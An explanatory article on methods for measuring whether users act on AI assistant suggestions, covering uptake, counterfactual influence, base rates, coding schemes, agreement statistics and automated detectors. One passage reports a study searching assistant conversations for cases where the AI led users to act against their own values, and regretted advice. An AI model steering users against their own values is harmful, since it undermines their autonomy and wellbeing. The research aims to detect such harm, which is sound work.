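# Measuring whether a user acted on an AI suggestion

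## Three questions behind "did the user act on it?"

AI assistants suggest things to do, say or believe when people ask how to word a difficult email, what to do about a sore knee or whether to leave a job. Measuring whether a user acted on a suggestion means comparing it with what the user later says or does, then working out how much of the similarity is due to the suggestion. The methods come from studies of conversation, teaching and recommender systems (software that picks which film or product to show next), and from causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to tell causes from coincidences.

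In an invented conversation, a user tells an assistant about being overworked, with too many projects, late evenings and a manager who keeps adding more. One sentence of the assistant's long reply is "Write a one-page list of your current tasks and show it to your manager". The user doesn't comment on it, and the conversation moves on to a spreadsheet formula and then a birthday present. Fourteen turns later, the user mentions seeing the manager tomorrow and writes, "I'm bringing her a sheet with everything on my plate".

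Most readers would say that the user acted on the suggestion. That verdict runs three questions together:

- Did the user do it? So far there is only a plan. The manager may cancel, or the sheet may stay in the user's bag.
- Does the content match the suggestion? It does, and closely, since a sheet with everything on one's plate is a list of current tasks. Yet the two sentences have no word in common except "a".
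- Would the user have done it anyway? A colleague may have recommended the same thing last week, or the manager may have asked for a list. Nothing in the conversation settles this.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had to separate these questions when they searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it had led users to act against their own values. They told the language model that labelled the conversations not to infer an action from phrases such as "I'm going to...", and not to infer that the AI caused an action merely because the user had discussed it with the AI. Under these rules, the message about the sheet does not prove that the user did anything, or that the assistant was the reason.

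### Saying what matches what

A *suggestion* is one specific thing the assistant proposed that the user could do, say or believe. The sentence about the list is a suggestion, but the sympathetic remarks around it are not. If the assistant also advised the user in the same reply to stop reading email after seven, that is a separate suggestion, and the user could follow either one without the other.

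*Exposure* means that the assistant displayed the suggestion to the user. The user may not have read it, since people skim long replies. But exposure is necessary, because a suggestion that the assistant drafted and never displayed cannot have influenced what the user did next.

*Uptake* means that the user's later words or actions contain the suggestion's content. The message about the sheet is uptake in words, and handing the sheet to the manager would be uptake in action. The suggestion need not be the cause, so a user who had been planning the list all week shows uptake too. *TraceMind* (2026), a study of people writing text with a language model, instead uses "uptake" to refer to whether the user has taken in the information. Someone could take in the advice about the list and then reject it, which would be uptake only in that sense.

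*Resemblance* is a score of how similar later user text is to a suggestion, and it depends on the method. A count of shared words would score the two sentences about the list close to zero, while a method that compares meanings should score them much higher. Resemblance is sometimes rather weak evidence of uptake. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write two pieces each about a short story by O. Henry, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. They then compared every piece with the suggestion for its task, including the pieces by people who had never seen that suggestion. On a similarity-of-meaning score with a maximum of 1, the pieces written with the suggestion averaged 0.676 and those written without it 0.642, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the resemblance in meaning was there without any exposure to the suggestion,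 presumably because everyone was writing about the same story. A measure of matching sentiment showed a clearer difference.

### What would have happened otherwise

*Influence* is the difference between what the user did after the suggestion and what they would have done without it. What they would have done is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. For the overworked user, the counterfactual has the same workload, manager and conversation, but without the one sentence about the list. If the user would have brought a sheet anyway, the sentence had no influence on whether the manager got one.

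Let Y₁ be 1 if the user brings a list after seeing the suggestion and 0 if not, and let Y₀ be the same outcome for the version without the suggestion. The suggestion's influence on this user is Y₁ − Y₀, which is 1 if it prompted the list, −1 if it discouraged the user from bringing one, and 0 if the user would have done the same either way. For a user who saw the suggestion, even a perfect record of events gives only Y₁, because nobody can observe what that user would have done without seeing it.

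It also matters what the suggestion is supposed to have influenced. The user may have intended all along to complain about the workload and taken only the idea of a written list from the assistant. In that case the suggestion had a good deal of influence on how the manager heard about the problem, but none on whether the manager heard about it. Welzel and Vincent's participants drew a similar distinction when asked whether they would have done the task differently without the suggestion. Of the 47, 28 indicated that they would have, with 15 mentioning different ideas or content and 11 mentioning different wording or grammar. These answers are guesses about what they would have done, and there is no particular reason to think people are good at such guesses. Still, 37 of the 47 reported using the suggestion, so even by their own account, more participants used it than would have done the task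 differently without it.

With many users, it is easier to estimate what someone would have done without the suggestion, because users who never saw it can serve as a comparison. The *base rate* is how often those users do the suggested thing anyway. For example, some overworked people bring their managers a list without any prompting from an assistant. Uptake among users who saw the suggestion means little until we know how many would do the same unprompted.

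In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured the base rate, which is how often physicians chose the AI's recommended plan without seeing its advice. They gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with 14 to 16 possible treatment plans for each. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without AI advice and received advice on the rest. Physicians deciding alone chose the plan the AI would have recommended 8.0% of the time, while those who saw it as a single recommendation chose it 26.8% of the time. The recommendation therefore raised the rate by about 19 percentage points on average, and crediting the AI with every matching decision would overstate its effect by nearly half. The base rate was low partly because there were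 so many plans to choose from. It is likely to be much higher for ordinary advice such as "talk to your manager".

### Match without influence, and influence without match

A user's actions may or may not match the AI's suggestion, and in either case the suggestion may or may not have influenced them. Any of these four combinations is plausible for the overworked user.

| | The suggestion made a difference | The suggestion made no difference |
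|---|---|---|
| **The user's action matches it** | The user had meant to keep quiet, reads the suggestion and brings a list. | The manager had already asked for a list, and the user would have brought one anyway. |
| **The user's action does not match it** | The user had meant to raise the workload, resents the advice and tells the manager that everything is fine. Or the user drops a plan to resign and asks for a week off. | The user skims past the sentence and works through the weekend, as usual. |

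A match without influence is the easiest case to misread because it looks like success. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, most participants recalled accepting a suggestion mainly because they broadly agreed with it. Their opinions may not have changed, though the suggestion could still have affected their wording or which of their opinions they wrote down.

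Researchers who study reliance on AI advice use two measures, both described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments. The agreement fraction is how often a person's decision agrees with the AI's advice, and the switch fraction is how often a person changes an initial decision after seeing the advice. A person who agrees with the AI might have made the same decision without it. To measure switching, an experimenter has to record the person's own decision first, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) formally defines the switching rate as the probability that the decision made with AI assistance differs from the one the same person would have made unaided. Ordinary chat doesn't record an initial decision, so nobody asked the overworked user about tomorrow's plans before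 the assistant replied.

An AI suggestion can influence a decision that doesn't match it, as often happened in the sepsis experiment. Many physicians who saw a recommendation chose a similar plan, for instance with the recommended fluids but a different choice about drugs to raise blood pressure. Seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case. Physicians shown a single recommendation chose one of the best available treatments in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by following it every time. Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that future studies should stop sorting decisions into "advice followed" and "advice not followed". The pension savers in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) would also be hard to sort that way. In that experiment, 400 South Korean employees revised an investment portfolio after an AI recommendation,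 and the typical reviser made about half the recommended change, plus other changes unrelated to the advice.

Averages can hide this kind of influence completely, because in the notation above a 1 for one person and a −1 for another add up to zero. Physicians chose a plan next to the recommended one 33.3% of the time on their own and 33.2% of the time with the recommendation on the screen, which looks like no effect. But the rate fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor, though the rise, unlike the fall, could be chance.

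### Who needs the answer

Product teams usually want to know whether suggestions are useful, but the easiest measure to get is acceptance, the share of suggestions that users click to keep. GitHub originally tuned its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, and that developers may accept code and delete it later. The company now also counts the characters that are both accepted and retained. This still measures uptake rather than usefulness, since a programmer may keep a line that he or she was about to type. Acceptance counts also miss some uptake. When Copilot works as an agent, it edits files by itself and the user never clicks to accept anything, so a sample record in GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* shows 2,342 added lines and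 an acceptance count of zero. Users may also act on a suggestion outside the product. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) found that after an assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, their searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, and standard web analytics credited the assistant with almost none of this increase. A team that counted clicks would likewise record the suggestion about the task list as ignored.

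Researchers who measure persuasion or dependence are more likely to mistake an attitude or a habit for an effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a 2026 experiment, suggests that asking people how much they liked advice is a poor way to measure its influence. Asking whether they followed it can also mislead. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a British trial by Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), 75.6% of those advised on a personal matter reported doing so, but so did 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Dependence is hard to measure because heavy users differ from light users to begin with. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot experiment in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared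 worse, so someone with only the usage figures might well have blamed the chatbot.

Safety teams estimating the harm from bad advice can overcount or undercount it. If they count every action that matches the advice, they blame the assistant for things users were going to do anyway. If they count only the cases where a user later reports acting on the advice, they miss most of the others. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it in 0.018% of conversations. They consider their figures for realised harm probably a lower bound, because people can regret following advice without telling the assistant. Harm can also result from something the user did not do, which a search for matching actions will not find. In the sepsis experiment, one group of physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid. When that advice was poor, they chose the listed treatments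 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for physicians deciding alone, and so passed over some good treatments.

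## Deciding what counts as a suggestion and as uptake

Someone has to list an assistant's suggestions before counting how many the user took up. Suppose the assistant gave the overworked user this advice: "Write a one-page list of your current tasks and show it to your manager. Stop reading work email after seven and take a real lunch break. You could also ask for a later deadline on one project, or see if a colleague can take one over. Above all, be kind to yourself."

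### Turning a reply into a list

A coder, a person who labels text by written rules, first splits compound advice wherever the user could sensibly follow one part without the other. Email and lunch are therefore two suggestions. Writing the list and showing it to the manager are harder to separate, because the list has little use if the manager never sees it. Treating them as one suggestion and recording an unshown list as partial uptake is simpler. A project could also split them, as long as all its coders treat such sentences the same way.

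The assistant mentioned the later deadline and the helpful colleague as options, without favouring either. Coders should separate options from recommendations and note which ones are alternatives to each other, because a user who needs only one of two alternatives will ignore the other even if it was good advice.

Specificity also needs a column, and a rough scale is enough: a general aim, a named action, or a named action with details such as a time or a person. Almost anything pleasant the user did next would match a general aim like "Be kind to yourself", so it is better to leave it off the list or report it separately.

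The coder then checks whether the user had raised any of the suggestions earlier in the conversation. If the user wrote "maybe I should just ask for more time" two turns before the reply, the coder marks the deadline suggestion as already raised, since an assistant can repeat a user's own idea.

| Suggestion | Recommendation or option | Specificity | Already voiced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-page task list and show it to the manager | Recommendation | Action with details | No |
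| Stop reading work email after seven | Recommendation | Action with details | No |
| Take a real lunch break | Recommendation | Action | No |
| Ask for a later deadline on one project | Option | Action | Yes, two turns earlier |
| See if a colleague can take over a project | Option | Action | No |

### Per suggestion or per reply

If the user took up only the list, the uptake rate is 20% counted by suggestion (one of five) and 100% counted by reply (one of one). Leaving out the deadline, which the user had already thought of, raises the rate per suggestion to 25% (one of four). All three figures are correct, and a reader who sees only one can't work out the others.

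The rate per reply rises with the number of suggestions in the reply. If users had an independent 20% chance of taking up each suggestion, the chance that they took up at least one of n suggestions would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one suggestion, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A developer could therefore raise this rate by making the assistant list more suggestions, without improving any of them. The rate per suggestion instead drops when the assistant offers several options and the user picks only one.

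The uptake rate also depends on how conversations are combined. If one user takes up 1 of 10 suggestions and another takes up 1 of 2, pooling them gives 2 out of 12, or 17%, while averaging the two users' rates gives 30%. *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of 107 group discussions of chess puzzles, reports a pooled rate. For each conversational move of a given type, such as a request for reasoning, success was a fitting response from another speaker within the next three utterances. Each move counted as at most one success, though one response could count for several earlier moves. The paper notes that this doesn't establish that the move elicited the response. A three-utterance limit would have missed the overworked user's sheet, which came up fourteen turns after the advice.

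### Uptake in the classroom

In classroom research, "uptake" has usually described something teachers do. Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, define it as building on what the other person has said, for example by acknowledging, repeating or rewording it. "High uptake" has meant that the teacher follows up a student's contribution with a question or an elaboration, a usage the paper traces to a 1982 article by James Collins and to later work by Martin Nystrand and others. Nystrand (2006), in *Research on the Role of Classroom Discourse as It Affects Reading Comprehension*, describes how researchers observed hundreds of US English lessons and measured uptake (mainly as follow-up questions), open-ended questions and time spent in discussion. Students in classes with more of all three remembered and understood their reading better. Nystrand contrasts such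 teaching with the habit of acknowledging a correct answer with "a mere nod" and moving on, often to another topic.

Demszky and colleagues had experienced raters grade 2,246 exchanges from US elementary maths lessons as low, mid or high uptake. When a child explained a subtraction and the teacher asked, "Why did we take away 10?", the raters graded the exchange high. They graded another exchange mid because the teacher only offered praise ("You got it. That's a good thought."). The researchers left out student remarks of fewer than five words, since a remark like "yes" gives a teacher little to build on. An AI suggestion like "Be kind to yourself" similarly gives a user little to act on.

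A teacher can show high uptake in this sense without agreeing with the student or doing anything afterwards. Likewise, a user who spent ten minutes arguing with the advice about the list would show high uptake of it. Two 2026 studies apply the classroom idea to AI, with the student taking up what the assistant offers. Both measure engagement with the assistant more than use of its suggestions.

Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, measured how far students went along with a tutor's hints and questions in more than 9,000 chats. A language model scored each student message by written criteria, from 1 (does what the tutor asked) to 5 (rejects the tutor's approach or demands another path). The researchers averaged the scores over each chat and converted the average, x, to an uptake score, u = (3 − x)/2, which ranges from +1 for full cooperation to −1 for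 rejection. Average uptake was between 0.59 and 0.80 in four collections of chats built for developing and testing AI tutors, some with simulated students. It was between 0.30 and 0.68 when real students used chatbots instructed to guide them towards answers, and −0.02 and −0.07 for two chatbots without such instructions.

These scores mostly measure who steers the conversation. A student who replies "I'm lost" gets +1 despite taking nothing from the hint, while one who responds with a related question of their own gets −0.5. The overworked user, who responded to the advice by asking about a spreadsheet, would have scored below zero at that point but later brought the spreadsheet. Averages also hide differences between chats, because a student can score 0 by sharing control throughout or by following the tutor for half the chat and resisting for the rest. Neagu and colleagues don't regard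 low uptake as necessarily bad for learning, since students may know better than the tutor what they need.

Zahra, Wang and colleagues' *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) covers students in two graduate research methods courses who used an assistant instructed to ask questions instead of giving answers. A researcher sorted the students' replies into types. Answering, asking a related question, revising a claim and challenging the assistant counted as uptake, but ignoring the question or redirecting the conversation did not. Students ignored about 25% of the assistant's questions and suggestions. In other cases, they replied with a basic "I understand" and then changed the subject. One student gave a proper one-sentence answer about reporting conflicting findings, then moved on to a question from the instructor.

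Several students asked identical questions on the same assignment, which suggests that they were pasting in the instructor's questions and working through them in order. They may have thought about the assistant's question later, outside the chat, but "I understand" is poor evidence that they did, and counting it as uptake would produce a much higher rate.

### A scale of evidence

It helps to record how strong the evidence is that the user followed a suggestion. This table lists invented messages from the overworked user, ordered from weakest evidence to strongest.

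| Evidence | Sample message | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Good idea, thanks." | Which of the five suggestions the user means |
| Restatement | "So, one page with all my tasks on it, for her to read." | Whether the user intends to do it |
| Stated plan | "I'm bringing her a sheet with everything on my plate." | Whether the sheet ever leaves the bag |
| Reported action | "I gave her the list this morning and she took two projects off me." | Whether the report is accurate |
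| Observed action | "Can you tidy this up before I print it?", with the finished list pasted below | Whether the manager sees it |

An acknowledgement makes it more likely that the user read the reply, but it isn't uptake as defined earlier because it contains none of the suggestion's content. Verbal uptake begins when the user restates the suggestion. Coders can record an action as observed only if they can see it, so the pasted list proves that the user wrote a list but not whether they showed it to anyone.

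Coders record the strongest evidence they find for each suggestion and the turn where they found it. What counts as uptake depends on the study's purpose. Restatement may be enough for a study of whether people absorb an assistant's ideas, but a study of injuries from bad medical advice needs evidence that users acted on it. This choice can affect the uptake rate more than any difference between two assistants. Suppose that out of 200 suggestions, users at least restate 24, at least plan to follow 14 and report following 5. The uptake rate is then 12%, 7% or 2.5%, depending on the definition, and a study can publish all three without extra coding.

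### Partial, adapted, rejected and reversed

A separate label records how the user's words or actions fit the suggestion. "I wrote it all down but lost my nerve and didn't show her" is partial uptake. "I talked her through my projects on the phone instead" is adapted uptake, because the user kept the purpose but changed the form. To tell an adaptation from an unrelated action, coders need to decide in advance which part of the suggestion is essential. If the essential part is giving the manager an overview of all current tasks, the phone call counts as adapted uptake, but telling her "I'm exhausted" doesn't.

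Rejection needs its own code because people tend to repeat an idea when they turn it down. A user who replies "You want me to hand her a list, like a schoolchild?" is restating the advice, so a coder who looked only for matching content would count the reply as uptake. Doing the opposite of the suggestion also counts as rejection.

Uptake is reversed when the user takes up a suggestion and later drops or undoes it, as in "I'd made the list, but I've binned it." GitHub found that programmers also do this with code they had accepted. Annotators should keep the original label and add the reversal with its own turn number, so that the result doesn't depend on where they stopped reading.

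The hardest distinction to judge is likely to be between following a suggestion and adapting it. When two people checked the model judge's scores in 282 of Neagu and colleagues' tutoring chats, they accepted 89.7% of the scores in chats where the student simply followed the tutor, compared with 56.8% in chats where the student typically followed but added something. In the latter chats, they often disagreed about which scores to accept.

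### Checking that coders agree

A simple way to check the coding is to have two people label the same suggestions independently and calculate how often they agree. When uptake is rare, though, this percentage will be high almost regardless of how well they label, because both will mark most suggestions as not taken up.

| | Ben: taken up | Ben: not taken up |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: taken up** | 4 | 6 |
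| **Ana: not taken up** | 6 | 184 |

They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%. But they agree on only 4 of the 16 cases where at least one of them found uptake. Nearly all the agreement is on suggestions that users clearly didn't act on.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement two coders would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Ana and Ben each marked 10 of the 200 suggestions, or 5%, as taken up. By chance, they would both choose "taken up" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time and "not taken up" 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each coder had marked half the suggestions as taken up and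 they had still disagreed on 12, agreement would still be 94%, but pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.88.

If Ben instead marked every suggestion "not taken up" without reading it, his agreement with Ana would rise to 95%, but kappa would drop to 0.

Some researchers criticise kappa, partly because a few disagreements about a rare label can lower it sharply. Neagu and colleagues instead used *Gwet's AC1*, which is more robust when one label is much more common than the other. With two labels, AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets pₑ to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the coders mark as taken up. Ana and Ben would get 0.93, but Ana and the person who reads nothing would get 0.95, so a high AC1 doesn't prove that coders can recognise rare uptake.

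The level of agreement in Neagu and colleagues' check depends heavily on the choice of statistic. The two raters accepted 78.9% of the judge's scores on average, and the AC1 between them was 0.58, which the researchers describe as moderate. Those two figures imply that the raters gave the same verdict on about 72% of chats and that Cohen's kappa would be between 0.16 and 0.25. Demszky and colleagues had three raters per exchange and report a Fleiss's kappa, the version for more than two raters, of 0.286 after at least five rounds of practice. They prefer a correlation between raters, which was 0.474, and consider their agreement comparable to that of established classroom observation schemes. Deciding whether a message describes a task list should be easier than grading how well a teacher listened. In Zahra and colleagues' study, one person coded uptake and there is no agreement figure, so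 a second reader might well have got a figure other than 25%.

When uptake is rare, it is safest to publish the four counts in the table so readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer. It also helps to double-code a set of transcripts that includes enough likely cases of uptake. Neagu and colleagues did this by sampling chats from every level of the judge's scores, though agreement in such a sample will differ from agreement in ordinary conversations.

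Coders can also disagree about which suggestions a reply contains. If Ana finds five suggestions in a reply and Ben finds seven, a kappa calculated on the five they share won't reflect the two they disagree on. Both coders should separately list the suggestions in a sample of replies and compare their lists before either looks for uptake.

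## Detecting a suggestion in the user's own wording

Two coders can read a few hundred conversations, but an assistant's logs may contain millions, so software has to process most of them. A *detector* is a program that compares a suggestion with a later user message and returns a score or a label. The detectors that need the least computation only match words. Others use more computation to compare meanings, but they can still wrongly label a message as uptake when it only shares a subject with the suggestion.

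### Shared words and phrases

The simplest detector counts words. It discards *stopwords* such as "the", "to" and "my", which appear in almost any text, and usually cuts the other words down to their stems so that "task" matches "tasks". The words left over are content words, and the overlap score is the share of the user's content words that also appear in the suggestion:

overlap = content words in both texts ÷ content words in the user's message

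The suggestion "Write a one-page list of your current tasks and show it to your manager" has seven content words (write, one-page, list, current, tasks, show and manager). The overworked user's message about the sheet has four (bringing, sheet, everything and plate), none of which appear in the suggestion. The table compares this message with two other invented ones.

| Later message | Is it uptake? | Share of the user's words | Share of the suggestion's words |
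|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm bringing her a sheet with everything on my plate" | Yes | 0/4 | 0/7 |
| "My manager handed me a new list of tasks" | No, it's unrelated | 3/5 | 3/7 |
| "I won't show my manager a list" | No, it's a refusal | 3/3 | 3/7 |

The score ranks the three messages in the reverse of the correct order. The refusal gets the maximum score because stopword lists often include "won't", so the program removes the only word that shows the user is refusing.

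The last column divides by the number of words in the suggestion instead, which matters when users write long messages. Someone who describes their whole week and mentions the list once would score close to zero on the first measure, however faithfully they repeated the advice. Demszky and colleagues tried both versions on 2,246 classroom exchanges, comparing a teacher's reply with the student's remark before it. The correlation with expert raters' grades was 0.440 when they divided by the words in the reply and 0.523 when they divided by the words in the student's remark. The number of words the teacher added didn't seem to matter much. The suggestion's word count is therefore probably the better denominator for chat, though the message about the sheet scores zero either way.

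Matching phrases, or *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words), instead of single words reduces false alarms. The line about the new list shares no three-word run with the suggestion. But the message about the sheet doesn't either, so phrase matching finds copied text and misses almost everything else.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) used phrase matching to measure copying. In the study, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers calculated what share of the n-grams in each finished text came from the AI. Writers rewarded for originality copied less than those rewarded for quality, but they kept using the assistant, and in the story task they spent up to 50% longer on their prompts. Someone who measured only n-gram overlap might have concluded that these writers had lost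 interest in the AI.

### Giving rare words more weight

"Manager" and "list" are weak evidence of uptake, since many people with jobs use both words every week. If the assistant had recommended an "Eisenhower matrix", a chart that sorts tasks by urgency and importance, and the user later mentioned drawing one, that term would be better evidence than all three matches in the line about the new list. The usual way to account for this is to weight each word by its *inverse document frequency*, log(N/df), where N is the number of texts in a reference collection and df is the number that contain the word, so a word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero.

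The weighted score depends heavily on the choice of reference collection. Suppose that in 10,000 messages on all subjects, "manager" appears in 1,000, "list" in 500, "tasks" in 400, "new" in 2,000 and "handed" in 100. With natural logarithms, the three shared words in the line about the new list have a combined weight of 8.5 out of 14.7, so the score is 0.58, slightly below the unweighted 0.60. In 10,000 messages about work, "manager" might appear in 5,000, "tasks" in 2,500 and "list" in 1,000. If the other two counts stay the same, the score drops to 0.41. Weighting can't help the message about the sheet because it has no matching words.

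Some older evidence suggests that rare words deserve the extra weight. *What Gets Echoed?* (Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds have to acknowledge the comment that persuaded them and explain why it did. Across about 36,000 of these explanations, 59.8% of the words came from the existing discussion, while the persuasive comments took 39.0% of their words from the original post.

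The 59.8% covers "the existing discussion", which includes the poster's own original post, so it doesn't measure how much people took from the argument that persuaded them. Of the words found only in the persuasive comment, 13.5% reappeared in the explanation, compared with 8.6% of those found only in the original post. Explanations were also much shorter than comments (about 80 words versus 218), which limits how many words could reappear. Still, these people said that a particular argument had changed their minds and left out most of its words, so a low overlap score is poor evidence that a suggestion had no effect.

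The words most likely to reappear were either very common or very rare. Common words turn up in any two English texts, but the repetition of rare words seems to depend on a real connection between the texts, because the pattern disappeared when Atkinson and colleagues compared posts with other posts chosen at random. It was still hard to predict which content words a poster would repeat. The best model had an F1 score of 0.286, compared with 0.116 for random guessing. F1 combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

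### Sentence embeddings

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a text. The model is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. To compare two lists a and b, programs usually calculate their cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

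Unlike a word count, an embedding can connect "a sheet with everything on my plate" with "a list of your current tasks". The message about the sheet should score well above the messages about the spreadsheet formula and the birthday present. But the line about the new list would probably score at least as high, because it mentions a manager, a list and tasks. The refusal probably would too. Embeddings are better at capturing what a message is about than who is giving the list to whom, or whether the user has agreed to act on the suggestion.

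In Demszky and colleagues' comparison, embeddings of whole utterances did worse than word counts. The best word count had a correlation of 0.523 with the raters' grades, compared with 0.448 for Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.390 for Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model. A hybrid method, which used embeddings of single words to find the nearest match in the teacher's reply for each word of the student's remark, reached 0.518. All these models date from 2021 or earlier, and the raters were grading how well teachers listened, so a modern embedding may be much better at finding a reworded suggestion. It would still be sensible to check that it beats a word count on the data in question.

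Choosing what score should count as a match is also hard. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes 0.80 as a commonly used threshold for high similarity, but a text can score fairly high against a suggestion its writer never saw, as in Welzel and Vincent's writing experiment. Jo and Raghavan add that the dimensions of an embedding have no clear interpretation and that millions of embedding models are available. A researcher who tries several could easily end up with the one that gives the most interesting result. One safeguard is to choose the model and threshold on one set of labelled conversations and report results on another.

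### Entailment

An entailment classifier takes two statements and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A researcher can look for uptake by using the user's message as the first statement and a version of the suggestion as the second, such as "The user plans to show the manager a written list of current tasks". The message about the new list neither implies nor contradicts this statement, and the refusal contradicts it, although word counts and embeddings give both messages high scores.

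But entailment is strict. The message about the sheet implies the statement only if "her" is the manager and "on my plate" refers to work, so the classifier also needs the user's earlier remark about seeing the manager tomorrow. The statement also doesn't cover adapted uptake. For example, a user who goes through all their projects with the manager by phone has not shown anyone a written list. The researcher therefore needs another statement for the essential part of the advice, such as "The user plans to give the manager an overview of all current tasks", and past-tense statements to separate reported actions from plans.

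### Next-turn classifiers

Demszky and colleagues' main method doesn't compare the two texts for similarity at all. They trained a classifier to distinguish a teacher's real reply from a random one, reasoning that there can be no uptake if the two are indistinguishable. Let s be the student's remark, t the teacher's real reply and T′ a reply drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. The classifier's output f(t, s) is its estimate of the probability that t is the real reply to s. The score is

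pJSD(t, s) = log 2 + ½ [log f(t, s) + E log(1 − f(T′, s))]

where E means the average over random replies. The name stands for pointwise Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the divergence itself is a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. (The paper prints a minus sign before the ½, apparently by mistake.) If the classifier can't tell real replies from random ones, every f is 0.5 and the score is 0. If it gives the real reply 0.9 and the random ones 0.1, the score is 0.59 in natural logarithms, close to the maximum of 0.69. In practice, the researchers used f(t, s) itself as the score, since the two rise and fall together.

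They trained it on 259,000 exchanges from maths lessons, online tutoring and Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls, with three random replies for each real one. It correlated with the raters' grades at 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement on the best word count's 0.523. It tended to give more credit than the word count did to sensible replies that repeated little, such as "and you think it's -?" after a student offered to prove an answer. Both methods missed subtler uptake. When a student pointed out that the teacher had written a one instead of a two, the teacher agreed and said thank you, but the reply scored low on both.

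The classifier's advantage was clearer in 4,604 written tutoring sessions, the part of the study's data most like a chat with an AI assistant. Its scores had a weak but statistically significant association with students' satisfaction (a standardised coefficient of 0.069), while repetition of the student's words had essentially none (0.008). The researchers suggest that repetition is useful in a noisy classroom but unnecessary in a one-to-one text chat, where each person can assume the other has read their message. Users of an AI assistant have just as little reason to repeat its advice. *Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), an open-source toolkit for analysing lessons and tutoring, includes a measure of uptake based on *Measuring Conversational Uptake*.

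The method needs some changes before it can detect suggestions, because it looks only at the next turn and the sheet came up much later. A researcher could train it on pairs of suggestions and later user messages, using random messages from other conversations on the same subject for comparison, as in the yoked comparison in the next section. If the random messages were about other subjects, the classifier could do well just by recognising the subject. Even with these changes, it would measure whether the message depends on the suggestion, and a refusal such as "I won't show my manager a list" depends on it as much as an acceptance does.

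### Model judges

A *model judge* is a language model instructed to label text by written criteria. It can use the whole conversation to identify who "her" refers to, and it can apply the distinctions human coders make between a plan and a report, or an adaptation and a refusal. A capable judge should label the message about the sheet as a stated plan and the line about the new list as unrelated.

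Results depend heavily on the criteria used. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, had a judge classify how the user engaged with the AI's output in each conversation as direct use, understanding, adaptation, critique, rejection or not applicable. "Direct use" covers users who appear to copy or use the output without edits or follow-up questions, and who, according to the instructions, "may thank Claude or signal they're done". Someone who writes "Good idea, thanks" and then forgets the advice could easily get this label. Each conversation also gets only one label, which can't show that a user took up one suggestion and rejected four.

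The judge should receive one suggestion at a time, along with the later message and several turns around it. It should be asked separately how strong the evidence is and how closely the user followed the advice. It should also quote the words that support its label, so that a program can check that the user wrote them.

Model judges handle paraphrase much better than word-overlap measures do. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of two answers, "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but share no words, so a word-overlap measure scores them at 0%. The study used a small judge, whose accuracy differed from that of a much larger model by 1.4% on average. Where the two differed, the small judge was usually stricter and marked less obvious rewordings as wrong. In a study of uptake, this kind of error would miss users who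 had put the advice in their own words.

Shared words can also mislead judges in the opposite direction. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested how language models rate the relevance of passages to a search query. The models rated passages too highly, and words from the query strongly influenced their ratings, especially when the passage contained the whole query. A judge with the same weakness might well accept the line about the new list. The overrating was milder when the models answered yes or no than when they used a graded scale, which is a reason to ask whether a message contains the suggestion before asking how strong the evidence is.

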